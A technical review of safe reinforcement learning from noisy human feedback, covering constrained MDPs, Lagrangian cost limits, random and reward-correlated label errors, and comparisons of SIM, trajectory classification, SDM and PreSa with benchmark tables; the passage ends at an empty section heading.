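# Telling unsafe behaviour from low-reward behaviour when learning safety costs from noisy human feedback

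## What an "unsafe" label can and cannot say

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, which measures how well it is doing its task. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory, and a contiguous part of it is a segment. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures unsafe behaviour such as collisions. The aim is to learn a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within a limit, the cost threshold.

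A machine can sometimes supply the cost, as when a simulator reports every contact between a robot arm and a shelf. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCasa*, a collection of simulated household robot runs, note that such signals are often unavailable once a robot works outside the simulator. In a preliminary comparison, the signals also disagreed substantially with human annotators' judgements. So people judge the agent's behaviour, and their judgements are used to train a network, called a cost model, to predict the cost. But a person who marks a run as bad may have seen danger, seen only slow and clumsy work, or made a mistake.

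### Reward, cost and the limit

The standard model of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give it for runs of fixed length. In slightly simpler symbols, the problem is:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

Here π is the policy, R(π) is the expected total reward of a run, C(π) is the expected total cost, and b is the cost threshold. Some authors reverse the signs and require a minimum harmlessness instead of a maximum cost, which is an equivalent constraint.

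The cost limit in a CMDP applies to an average. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the average is taken over starting states and random disturbances. A policy whose runs cost 0 half the time and 2 the other half satisfies a limit of 1, although half of its runs exceed that limit. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) defines a trajectory as unsafe when its summed cost exceeds the limit, and a policy as safe when its expected cost does not. Human raters nearly always judge single trajectories, so even perfect labels cannot be applied to the CMDP's constraint without a further step.

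A common way to enforce the limit is the Lagrangian method, which combines reward and cost in one quantity:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − b)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, works as a price per unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy on reward minus λ times cost, and then the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C(π) − b))

where η is a small step size. If the limit is 1, the current policy costs 3 and η is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.2. Once the cost drops below the limit the multiplier falls again, and reward counts for more.

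Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight sets only the trade-off between the objective and the constraint, and that nobody knows beforehand what level of the constraint a given weight will produce. In one of their examples, a neural network must work without at least half of its parameters, and finding an acceptable fixed weight takes seven full training runs.

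In some problems no fixed weight works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and otherwise as much time as possible in the third. Tossing a coin between the permitted moves solves the task, but no fixed weighted sum of the three rewards reliably leads a learner to that policy, because unequal weights draw the agent towards the places with higher weighted rewards and equal weights give every policy the same total. Ordinary multiplier updates do not in general converge to an optimal policy there either. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose giving the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and continuing to update the multiplier while the agent runs.

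A human rater who gives one overall verdict on a run has already given its danger some weight, which the verdict doesn't reveal.

### What raters provide

People give two basic kinds of feedback. A safety label is a yes-or-no judgement of whether one trajectory or segment is safe. A preference is a judgement that one of two trajectories is better in reward, in safety or overall.

The usual mathematical account of preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each trajectory τ a score S(τ), the sum of a per-step score over all its steps, and it turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

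P(rater prefers τ₁ to τ₀) = σ(S(τ₁) − S(τ₀)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

When the question is which run is safer, the score is minus the total cost. The curve σ, the sigmoid, rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the scores are equal. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard way of fitting such a model, which is to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

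loss = −[y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P)]

where y is 1 if the rater preferred τ₁ and 0 if the rater preferred τ₀. Suppose the model puts the probability at 0.9. If the rater agrees, the loss is about 0.1; if the rater disagrees, it is about 2.3. A confident prediction that meets a contrary answer therefore has a large effect on training, and it has that effect even when the contrary answer is a slip.

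Only differences between scores enter the Bradley-Terry formula. Two runs with costs 0 and 1 produce exactly the same preferences as two runs with costs 5 and 6, so no quantity of "which is safer?" answers can reveal whether both runs, one of them or neither exceeds the limit. Someone has to judge a run by itself. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accordingly use three one-bit questions: which of two runs is more helpful, which is less harmful, and whether a given run is acceptable. Written in terms of cost, their formula for the last of these is:

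P(rater says "safe") = σ(b − C(τ))

where C(τ) is the total cost of the run. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer a helpful way to read it: the rater is comparing the run with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the limit.

The formula also ties the size of a learned cost to how far evaluators agree, which need not track how much damage a run does. Chen and colleagues show the same pair of runs to many evaluators and infer the gap in cost from the share who call one run safer. If 73 in 100 do, the gap is about 1, because σ(1) is about 0.73. If all 100 do, the gap is large, but the answers barely constrain its size.

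### Four drives

An invented example shows the problem with having a rater give one overall judgement. Four drives over the same route differ in speed and in whether the car scrapes a barrier. The cost limit is zero, so any scrape exceeds it.

| Drive | Reward | Cost | Reward − 3 × cost | Reward − 6 × cost | Reward − 8 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and clean | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast with a scrape | 10 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
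| Slow and clean | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow with a scrape | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −4 |

If a rater privately takes off 6 points for a scrape and 6 for slowness, the fast scraped drive and the slow clean drive get the same overall score. Both are bad if the rater calls only scores above 5 good, and both are good if the bar is 3, so no bar separates the two drives that break the limit from the two that respect it. Swapping the words "slow" and "scraped" in the table would leave the column of scores unchanged, so the scores don't show which deduction came from a broken limit and which from mediocre driving.

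With a multiplier of 3, the scraped drive ranks above the slow clean one, 7 to 4. With a multiplier of 8, the clean drive ranks higher, 4 to 2, and a threshold of 3 classifies all four drives correctly. But a very slow clean drive with a reward of 1 would score 1, below the fast drive with the scrape. For any fixed weight, a safe run with a low enough reward ranks below an unsafe run with a high enough reward. A learner can infer from an overall preference for the slow clean drive over the fast scraped one that this rater's weight is above 6, but not that scrapes are forbidden.

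Robots produce all four combinations in practice. Kim and colleagues ran a pretrained robot policy 600 times on six pick-and-place tasks in a simulated kitchen, and two annotators watched the videos for drops and collisions. Removing 80 runs that the annotators had flagged for review, many of them ambiguous, left 520. Of these, 358 were safe successes, 41 unsafe successes, 79 safe failures and 42 unsafe failures. In an unsafe success, the robot might drop an object that happens to land on its target.

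On these counts, a rater who called a run bad if it failed or was unsafe would mark 162 runs, of which 79, about half, would be safe. A rater who marked only failures would miss 41 of the 83 unsafe runs, also about half.

### Merged, coarse and wrong labels

The drives illustrate the merged label, a single good-or-bad judgement that mixes reward and safety. Raters also mix the two differently. In the interviews behind *FARPLS* (2024), a system that helps people compare robot trajectories, every participant named either safety or efficiency as the top criterion. A rater who puts safety first and one who puts efficiency first could give opposite answers about the fast scraped drive and the slow clean one without either making an error. Averaging their answers produces a compromise weighting that neither rater holds.

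A label can also be coarse, even when the rater considers only safety. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, the limit on harm is zero and the rater labels the run "unsafe". The harm may lie at any step or combination of steps. A "safe" label would be far more informative, since it would mean that none of the 1,000 steps was harmful. With a limit above zero, a "safe" label loses this advantage, because a run can contain several harmful steps and still stay within the limit.

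Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps led to the label. A single comparison can't settle this under the Bradley-Terry formula, because the formula uses only totals, so a small change in the predicted cost of any step has an equal effect on the prediction. A learner has to compare many runs to find which steps recur in the unsafe ones, and this can mislead it. If drivers usually brake hard just before a collision, hard braking will appear in most unsafe runs, and a cost model may come to treat the braking as the danger. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) studies the case where a safety monitor halts the run and the only label is at the halt, which doesn't identify the earlier actions that led to the violation.

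Asking annotators or software to mark when danger begins would reduce the problem. In *SafeCasa*, a fine-tuned vision-language model's top four guesses included the true onset in nearly 90% of unsafe runs that came from human operators or from deliberate disturbances of their demonstrations, and in nearly all unsafe runs of the robot's own policy. Its single best guess was much less reliable. The test was also easier than deployment would be, because the researchers sampled video frames densely around the true onset.

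Finally, labels can be wrong. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, compared automatic safety checks with human judgements on 240 videos. The reviewers had the specific safety requirement for each task. They confirmed about 96% of the violations that the software found, and the software found about 99% of the violations that they saw. *SafeStage* still does not treat the human labels as error-free, because brief contacts and small breaches of clearance are hard to see on video.

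Driving seems to be harder to judge. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) reports that annotators missed critical visual details and that human drivers range from conservative to aggressive in what they consider safe. Two of the researchers who annotated drives at first gave noisy labels on ambiguous cases, especially when the task required a strict worst-case judgement. The paper concludes that people can learn to label consistently if they see calibrated examples first. Such training probably does more to reduce disagreement about where the limit lies than to help annotators notice a scrape they would otherwise miss.

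### When errors strike at random

The simplest model of label error is the random flip, in which every trajectory has the same probability of being mislabelled. When violations are rare, random flips can make most "unsafe" labels wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of 1,000 trajectories violate the limit and raters get 10% of labels wrong. They mark 45 of the 50 violations and 95 of the 950 safe trajectories as unsafe, so 95 of the 140 "unsafe" labels, or about 68%, are wrong. Only 5 of the 860 "safe" labels are wrong, or about 0.6%.

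The share of "unsafe" labels that are wrong depends heavily on how common violations are. At the 16% rate of unsafe runs in the kitchen data, 10% flips would make about 37% of the "unsafe" labels wrong. Having three people label every trajectory and taking the majority label reduces the error rate per trajectory from 10% to 2.8%, and the share of wrong "unsafe" labels in the 5% example from 68% to about 35%. This holds only if the three err independently, and people who watch the same video from the same bad angle will tend to miss the same scrape.

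A majority of false alarms sounds fatal, but in principle a learner can recover from it. Let p be the probability that an error-free rater would call a trajectory unsafe, and let e be the flip rate. The observed probability of an "unsafe" label is then:

observed probability = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = (1 − 2e) × p + e

This is a special case of a formula that Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove for more general errors in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. With 10% flips, a true probability of 0 becomes 0.1, 1 becomes 0.9, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. As long as e is under one half, the line slopes upwards, so trajectories keep their order and the 50% boundary doesn't move. Among many similar runs, about 10% carry an "unsafe" label if the runs are safe and about 90% if they are dangerous, so the difference is clear even though most individual "unsafe" labels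 are false. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) extends the guarantee to more than two classes, in the limit of unlimited data.

The reassurance has limits that matter for safety work.

- Real data sets are finite. Flips shrink every gap between trajectories by the factor 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of that factor. At 10% flips this is about 1.6 times as many labels, and at 40% it is 25 times as many.
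- Only the 50% boundary stays put. A cautious engineer may want to reject any trajectory with more than a 20% chance of being unsafe. With 10% flips the matching cut-off on the observed labels is 26%, and Menon and colleagues point out that finding it requires knowledge of the flip rate.
- Order survives, but the size of a cost does not. In the sigmoid model, true probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 correspond to costs about 4.6 units apart. After 10% flips the same two trajectories appear less than 0.1 apart. A CMDP adds costs up and compares the average with a limit, so this compression can make severe violations look hardly worse than ordinary ones.

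The learner must also be flexible enough to fit the true pattern. Menon and colleagues cite an earlier result by Long and Servedio in which some widely used linear methods do no better than guessing when labels are flipped purely at random.

### When errors follow the reward

Label error is reward-correlated when the mistakes fall mostly on low-reward trajectories or mostly on high-reward ones. In the typical case, a rater finds a slow drive irritating and labels it unsafe.

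When flip rates differ between trajectories, they can make the safer one look more dangerous, even if both rates are under one half. In another illustrative example, a slow drive has a true probability of 0.1 of being unsafe, and raters flip its label 40% of the time. A fast drive has a true probability of 0.4, and raters flip its label 5% of the time. The formula gives observed probabilities of 0.42 for the slow drive and 0.41 for the fast one, so the slow drive looks slightly more dangerous.

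The 50% boundary still holds in that example because, on any given drive, raters are equally likely to mislabel unsafe and safe behaviour. It no longer holds when raters make only one kind of error. Suppose they never overlook a real danger on slow drives but call 30% of the safe ones unsafe. A slow drive with a 0.3 probability of being unsafe then has a 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51 probability of being labelled unsafe, which is above the boundary.

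In the four-drive example, suppose raters label the slow clean drive unsafe 60% of the time and the fast scraped drive unsafe only 40% of the time, because its speed impresses them. They judge the other two drives correctly. More labels from the same raters would only confirm these percentages.

The Lagrangian method cannot fix this, and it can make it worse. If the cost model learns a cost of 0.6 for the slow clean drive and 0.4 for the scraped one, their combined scores are 4 − 0.6λ and 10 − 0.4λ. The scraped drive leads by 6 points when λ is zero, and its lead grows by 0.2 for each unit that λ rises. If an engineer sees too many scrapes and tightens the limit, λ will rise and the method will favour the scraped drive even more.

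A learner cannot detect this error from the labels. If raters label a drive unsafe 60% of the time, it may really be unsafe 60% of the time and the raters accurate, or it may always be safe and the raters wrong 60% of the time. When labels flip at random, a single error rate, e, is enough to correct the observed share. When the error depends on the kind of trajectory, the correction needs a separate rate for each kind. Those rates must come from outside the labels, for example from contact sensors or from carefully rechecking a sample of slow drives.

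Some patterns of error are harmless. Menon and colleagues show that if raters err most on cases that are truly close to 50-50 and less on clear ones, then under some technical conditions the errors don't change the ranking of trajectories from least to most unsafe. Errors become a problem when their rate depends on something other than how unsafe the trajectory is, and reward is an obvious candidate.

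Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for the tendency to judge risks and benefits from one general feeling about a thing. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked 602 Swedish adults to rate 64 activities, from playing chess to skydiving. The activities' average risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.85 when the same people rated both, and at −0.86 when one group rated only risk and another only benefit. Asking about safety on a separate form may therefore not be enough to prevent approval from influencing the answer. However, the study had no measure of true risk, so some of the correlation may reflect the activities' actual risks and benefits, and the correlation within individual participants was weaker, averaging −0.50.

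Weaker evidence from robots suggests the same. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, staged a rescue in which a robot drove past 30 bystanders and carried 31 other participants. The researchers fitted a safety index to each person's ratings. This index correlated with belief that the robot had completed its task, at 0.53 among bystanders and 0.37 among the people carried. These are correlations between opinions, and the study did not count labelling errors. But they suggest that people will be more inclined to label a doubtful run safe if it visibly succeeds.

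Replacing people with language models does not remove the problem. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested models that judge whether a text is safe and found that irrelevant features can sway them. The features it tested include an apology and a closing offer of further help.

Methods that filter out bad labels mostly assume that labels are flipped at random. Li and colleagues tested one of them, RIME, on simulated walking and running robots with 10% to 40% of preferences wrong. When the errors depended on features of the trajectories, RIME did markedly worse in some settings, and methods with no filter outperformed it in most. On one walking task, however, errors linked to the force of the robot's movements were easier to filter than random ones. The preferences concerned reward, not safety, so the result applies to safety labels only by analogy.

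Research on learned safety costs has so far tested little label noise other than random flips. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) assumes noise-free feedback and lists this as a limitation, *Certified Safety Curation* takes its labels from the benchmark's cost function, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) flips randomly chosen safety labels. Good results under these conditions are a reason to trust a method with careless raters, but a much weaker reason to trust it with raters who label slow driving unsafe because they dislike it.

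## One merged label or two separate ones: SIM, trajectory classification and PreSa

Raters who confuse danger with poor performance mislead the learner only if it needs to tell the two apart. Two earlier methods from Pradeep Varakantham's group at Singapore Management University, SIM and trajectory classification, deliberately put dangerous runs and poor runs under one label. A later method from the group, PreSa, collects separate labels for reward and safety.

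### SIM: imitate the good runs, avoid the bad ones

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, introduced SIM, short for self-imitation safe reinforcement learning. It sorts runs by two reward thresholds, R_G and R_B, and the cost limit b:

good: R(τ) ≥ R_G and C(τ) ≤ b

bad: R(τ) < R_B or C(τ) > b

R(τ) and C(τ) are the total reward and total cost of run τ. A safe run with a reward between the two thresholds gets neither label. In the earlier example of four drives, with R_G at 8 and R_B at 5, only the fast clean drive is good. The slow clean drive is in the bad set with the two scraped ones.

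The argument for merging is that the goal in a CMDP is high reward within the cost limit, and neither an unsafe run nor a low-reward one achieves that. Merging also has a practical benefit, since SIM needs only a label for each finished run and no cost model. Many other methods estimate at each step how much cost lies ahead, and Hoang and colleagues argue that errors in these estimates make a policy too timid or too reckless.

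In SIM, software produces the merged label. The software already has the reward, so a human rater would only have to say whether a run broke the limit, which is easier than giving one overall verdict.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent carries out a batch of runs with its current policy.
2. SIM adds the good and bad runs to two growing sets. R_G stays at the average reward of the starting policy, while R_B follows the batch, at one standard deviation below its average.
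3. A classifier learns to distinguish the states and actions of the bad runs from those of the good runs and the agent's latest runs.
4. The agent changes its policy to steer away from whatever the classifier associates with bad runs.

The agent therefore never trains on the reward itself. It learns about reward only through the way SIM sorts the runs.

Hoang and colleagues prove that this kind of sorting can improve a policy that already meets the limit on average. Suppose the agent stops producing runs with both a reward at or below average and a cost above the limit, and keeps the other runs in the same proportions. If the environment allows such a policy, it earns at least as much as before and still meets the limit. But the proof covers only the removal of runs that fail on both counts, while the algorithm also rejects runs that fail on just one. In the proof's example, one safe run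 has the same low reward as the rejected run and still counts as good. Rejecting runs that fail on either count would leave only safe runs, but the average reward could fall because some of the rejected runs had high rewards.

On six simulated navigation tasks, SIM earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limit. Versions that learned from only good runs or only bad runs did worse. Two further tests hid the cost function and used a simulated judge that reported, without error, which runs had broken the limit. SIM still learned safe policies with competitive rewards.

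SIM needs a supply of good runs. Hoang and colleagues obtained them by first training a policy with a Lagrangian method under a looser limit, 28 instead of 18, and they note that SIM will not work where safe runs are hard to generate. Merging also loses the most information in those cases. Suppose a road is so icy that nobody can drive it fast without a scrape. The good set is then empty, and the slow clean drive is in the bad set with the scraped ones, so the labels give the learner no reason to choose it even though it is the right answer.

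Merging also changes which rating errors matter. If raters call slow, safe drives unsafe, SIM's sets stay the same, because those drives are in the bad set anyway. But if a rater is so impressed by a fast drive that they don't mention the scrape, the error is serious, because the drive enters the good set and SIM imitates it.

### Trajectory classification

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, apply the idea to offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed collection of recorded runs. The method splits the runs into safe and unsafe at the cost limit, then ranks the safe ones by reward. It labels the top x% of the safe runs "desirable" and labels the bottom y% and every unsafe run "undesirable".

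Each run also has a weight, which is 1 for all unsafe runs. For undesirable safe runs, the weight rises as the reward falls, up to 1. A safe run with the lowest reward in the data therefore counts as heavily against the policy as a collision does.

The policy itself serves as the classifier. The researchers first train a reference policy, π_ref, to copy the recorded behaviour. They then score each run by how much more likely the new policy π makes its actions. Leaving out a discount for later steps, the score is:

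S(τ) = sum over steps of log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

where a is the action taken in state s. The predicted probability that a run is desirable is σ(α × S(τ)), where α is a scaling constant. Training minimises a weighted cross-entropy loss, which raises the score of desirable runs and lowers that of undesirable ones. There is one network to train and no multiplier to adjust, and Gong and colleagues present this as a gain in stability.

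The drawback is that engineers get no cost model to inspect or reuse with a different limit. Merged labels can still yield a cost model, though. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns a cost for individual states and actions from whole runs marked only as "non-preferred".

Gong and colleagues tested their method on 38 simulated tasks from SafetyGym, BulletGym and MetaDrive. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the data and 1 is the highest, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit. The method's average reward was 0.40 in SafetyGym, 0.61 in BulletGym and 0.53 in MetaDrive, with average costs of 0.92, 0.52 and 0.55. A policy that copied the safe runs also stayed within the limit on average, but its rewards were lower, at 0.34, 0.52 and 0.18.

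These results are weaker evidence for merging than they seem. Gong and colleagues set y to 0% in BulletGym and MetaDrive, so no safe run counted as undesirable on those 17 tasks. They merged slow safe runs with unsafe ones only in SafetyGym, where y was 50%. The method exceeded the limit on four of the 21 SafetyGym tasks and on none in the other two suites, although SafetyGym may just be harder. They also varied y on two tasks. On one, the cost was lowest when the undesirable set contained no slow safe runs. On the other, adding such runs reduced both cost and reward.

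### SIM against a version that keeps safety separate

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) suspected that merging the two labels is a mistake when the cost function is unknown. They tested SIM and a variant, Safe Distribution Matching (SDM), alongside RLSF, their own method for learning a cost from feedback. SDM labels a run good if it respects the cost limit and bad otherwise, whatever its reward. Software generated the safety feedback from the true cost, and SIM and SDM both received it for every run.

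The table gives averages over six training runs. For the first seven tasks, "harm" is the number of violations as a percentage of the length of a run, and the limit is zero. For the last four, "harm" is the total cost, and the limit is in brackets.

| Task | SIM return | SIM harm | SDM return | SDM harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 22.3 | 35.2% | 36.2 | 11.4% |
| Car Circle | 6.3 | 4.5% | 5.2 | 6.2% |
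| Biased Pendulum | 577 | 48.6% | 496 | 39.9% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 2.2 | 13.3% | 87.0 | 92.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 257 | 0.0% | 3,032 | 59.4% |
| Hopper | 990 | 0.0% | 1,098 | 0.0% |
| Walker2d | 993 | 0.0% | 2,196 | 1.6% |
| Point Goal (40) | 10.9 | 52.8 | 1.6 | 30.6 |
| Car Goal (40) | 10.9 | 33.3 | 1.1 | 34.7 |
| Point Push (35) | 3.6 | 45.4 | 0.2 | 22.9 |
| Car Push (35) | 1.6 | 36.6 | −3.0 | 23.3 |

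Neither method is consistently safer. In Point Circle, where the agent must circle a point without crossing two boundaries, SDM earned more than SIM and broke the limit about a third as often. In HalfCheetah, a running task with a speed limit, SDM earned a return of 3,032 but broke the limit 59% of the time, while SIM never broke it but earned only 257. On the four Goal and Push tasks, SDM stayed within the limit on all four but achieved almost nothing, while SIM earned more but exceeded the limit on three. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. In Car Circle, the violation rates of 4.5% and 6.2% have standard errors of about 4 and 6 points.

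The labels are not the only difference between the two methods. Let D(π) measure how far the agent's behaviour, pooled with the good runs, lies from the bad runs. The two objectives are then:

SIM: maximise D(π)

SDM: maximise R(π) + w × D(π)

where w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. SDM trains on the reward directly, and SIM sees reward only through its labels. This may explain HalfCheetah better than the labels do. The reward there runs into the thousands, so with a fixed w it could easily swamp the safety term. That is the familiar weakness of fixed weights, and an adjustable multiplier might have cured it without any change to the labels.

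SIM's poor result in HalfCheetah probably has another cause too. Chirra and colleagues also ran SIM there with the cost function known, and its best run had a return of 2,498 with almost no violations. But SIM's labels depend only on whether each run broke the limit, which the feedback supplied, so hiding the cost function should not have changed them. Part of the gap between the two results must come from comparing a best run with an average. The starting policy may explain another part, since Hoang and colleagues normally prepared theirs with a method that used the true cost.

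### How PreSa learns from two kinds of answer

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* introduces PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment). A rater sees two segments of behaviour and says which did the task better and whether each was safe, but never has to say which was safer. For the fast scraped drive and the slow clean one, the rater would say that the fast drive did the task better but was unsafe, and that the slow one was safe. SIM would put both drives in the bad set.

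Like trajectory classification, PreSa trains the policy directly, on the grounds that errors in separately learned reward and cost models accumulate over long tasks. Training starts from a reference policy that copies all the recorded segments. The score S(τ) is the same as before, but applied to segments.

**Reward preferences.** PreSa takes its preference loss from an earlier method, contrastive preference learning. That method assumes that people prefer the segment whose actions come closer to those of an ideal policy. The measure of closeness is an action's advantage, which is higher the better the action compares with following the ideal policy. In a standard version of reinforcement learning that penalises departures from a reference policy, the advantage equals α × log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)), where π* is the ideal policy. PreSa substitutes the policy it is training for π*, which gives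 a Bradley-Terry formula with no reward model in it:

P(rater prefers τ₁ to τ₀) = σ(α × (S(τ₁) − S(τ₀)))

The loss is −log P for the answer the rater gave. At the start the policy equals the reference, so P is 0.5 for every answer and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the segments last 64 steps and α is 0.2. If the policy makes each action in the preferred segment 10% more likely than the reference does, and each action in the other segment 10% less likely, P rises to 0.93 and the loss falls to 0.07.

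**Safety labels.** PreSa gives each segment a utility:

u(τ) = β × S(τ) − z

where β is another scaling constant and z is the average of β × S(τ) over the recorded segments. The loss is λ_s × (1 − σ(u)) for a safe segment and λ_u × (1 − σ(−u)) for an unsafe one, where λ_s and λ_u are weights. To reduce it, the policy must make safe segments more likely than average and unsafe segments less likely.

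The design comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. It holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point, become less sensitive to changes further from that point, and feel losses more strongly than gains. PreSa follows the theory only loosely, because its weights come from tuning rather than from measurements of raters. In BulletGym the unsafe segments together carry ten times the weight of the safe ones, but in SafetyGym they carry half as much weight as the safe ones.

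The shape of the loss offers some protection against random label flips. With equal weights of 1, a segment's losses under the two possible labels always add up to 1. If raters flip labels at a rate e, the expected loss is therefore:

(1 − 2e) × (loss with the correct label) + e

For any e below one half, the policy that minimises this also minimises the loss without errors. Cross-entropy lacks this property, because its loss can grow without limit when a confident prediction is compared with a wrong label.

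Weighting the two labels unequally weakens the protection. When 10% of labels are flipped and an "unsafe" label weighs more than nine times as much as a "safe" one, the safe segments wrongly labelled unsafe outweigh those labelled correctly, and the loss pushes the policy away from safe segments. PreSa's settings exceed that ratio on at least one benchmark task, DroneRun.

PreSa treats σ(u) as the predicted probability that a segment is safe and σ(−u) as the probability that it is unsafe. The policy must assign the raters' labels an average probability of at least δ, which the researchers set to 0.95 in BulletGym and 0.9 in SafetyGym. They first define this requirement for each segment, but training enforces only the average. Across 20,000 segments, an average of 0.95 allows 1,000 completely wrong predictions, all of which could be for unsafe segments.

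Label errors also interfere with δ. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a policy that predicts the truth with certainty scores 0.90. A policy can reach 0.95 only by fitting some of the mistakes.

**The Lagrangian.** PreSa combines the two parts with a multiplier ν, which is never negative. Leaving out the weights, it minimises the following over policies while maximising it over ν:

preference loss + ν × (δ − average probability of the correct safety label)

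While the policy predicts the labels too poorly, ν rises and safety counts for more. Once the average exceeds δ, ν falls and the reward preferences count for more again. In a test on the BallRun task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 1.94 to 0.09 and the reward from 0.35 to 0.19.

This resembles the usual Lagrangian method, but a CMDP limits the expected cost of the agent's behaviour, whereas PreSa sets a minimum for how well the policy predicts labels on recorded behaviour. A stricter cost limit would require new labels, because raising δ only makes the policy have to match the existing ones more closely.

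### What PreSa's guarantee covers

The researchers prove a bound on how far PreSa's safety score can mislead. Let F̂ be the average probability that the policy gives to the correct label on N labelled segments, and let F be the same average over the whole distribution from which those segments came. With probability at least 1 − ε, every policy the network can represent satisfies:

|F − F̂| ≤ 2 × ℜ + √(ln(2/ε) / (2N))

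With 20,000 segments and ε at 0.05, the last term is about 0.01. The other term, ℜ, is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the network could fit random labels. The researchers do not calculate it for their networks. For a network flexible enough to fit any labels, 2 × ℜ approaches 1, and the bound becomes uninformative because F and F̂ both lie between 0 and 1.

The bound does not support the researchers' conclusion that a policy that is safe by this measure on the data will, with high confidence, remain safe in use. It applies to new segments from the same source as the old ones, but a trained policy can drive into situations that the recorded runs never contained. It also concerns agreement with the labels, so if raters consistently call slow driving unsafe, a policy can score well by agreeing with them. The proof also assumes that the segments are independent, which is doubtful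 for segments cut from the same runs.

### PreSa against a merged label

The benchmark used the same 38 tasks as trajectory classification, with 10,000 pairs of segments per task. Software marked the segment with more reward as preferred, and labelled each segment safe or unsafe by comparing its true cost with a limit scaled to the segment's length. This scaling makes the labels stricter than the original limit. If the limit is 20 for a run of 1,000 steps, it is 2 for a segment of 100 steps. A run with a cost of 5 in one short burst and none elsewhere is within the limit, but the segment containing the burst is labelled unsafe.

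The merged alternative, Binary Alignment, labels a segment good if it is both safe and preferred to its partner, and bad otherwise. It then trains on these labels with PreSa's safety loss alone. Binary Alignment and PreSa share this loss, a reference policy and a set of recorded segments, so they make a closer comparison than SIM and SDM do.

The researchers also adapted Safe RLHF, which learns separate reward and cost models and was designed for language models. The table shows average reward and cost across all tasks in each suite.

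| Suite | Binary Alignment | PreSa | Safe RLHF variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (21 tasks) | 0.03 / 1.22 | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.32 / 1.70 |
| BulletGym (8 tasks) | 0.23 / 1.27 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 1.49 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 1.25 |

PreSa's average cost in SafetyGym is over the limit in the full results, which are in an appendix. Two running tasks with speed limits, on which its cost was 5.89 and 4.11, account for much of the excess. The paper's main results cover only 17 selected tasks, and on those PreSa is within the limit in all three suites, with a SafetyGym cost of 0.78.

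PreSa stayed within the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks and Binary Alignment on 28. The difference in reward is much larger. In MetaDrive, both methods were safe on every task, but Binary Alignment earned no reward. In this comparison, separate labels mostly improved driving and made it only a little safer.

The way Binary Alignment merges the labels explains part of this. Whether a segment is "preferred" depends on the segment it is paired with, so a safe, low-reward segment can be labelled good and a high-reward one bad. When the fast drive with the scrape is compared with the slow, clean one, both are labelled bad, the first because of the scrape and the second because it lost the comparison. SIM avoids this dependence on pairing by using a fixed threshold for a good reward, so Binary Alignment is not the strongest form of merging.

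Another experiment suggests that it is useful to know the reward of unsafe segments. The researchers removed every preference in which the rater had favoured an unsafe segment, including all pairs of two unsafe ones. On the BulletGym tasks, average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because PreSa trained on only 500 unfiltered pairs still had a reward of 0.43 and a cost of 1.09. Comparing two dangerous drives can still help a model learn which style of driving gets to the destination, and that information is lost if both are just labelled "bad".

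In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) also use preferences to adapt an existing policy without fully retraining it. They report over 60% fewer violations and catastrophic failures, with the policy's original reward behaviour intact.

### Wrong answers about safety and about reward

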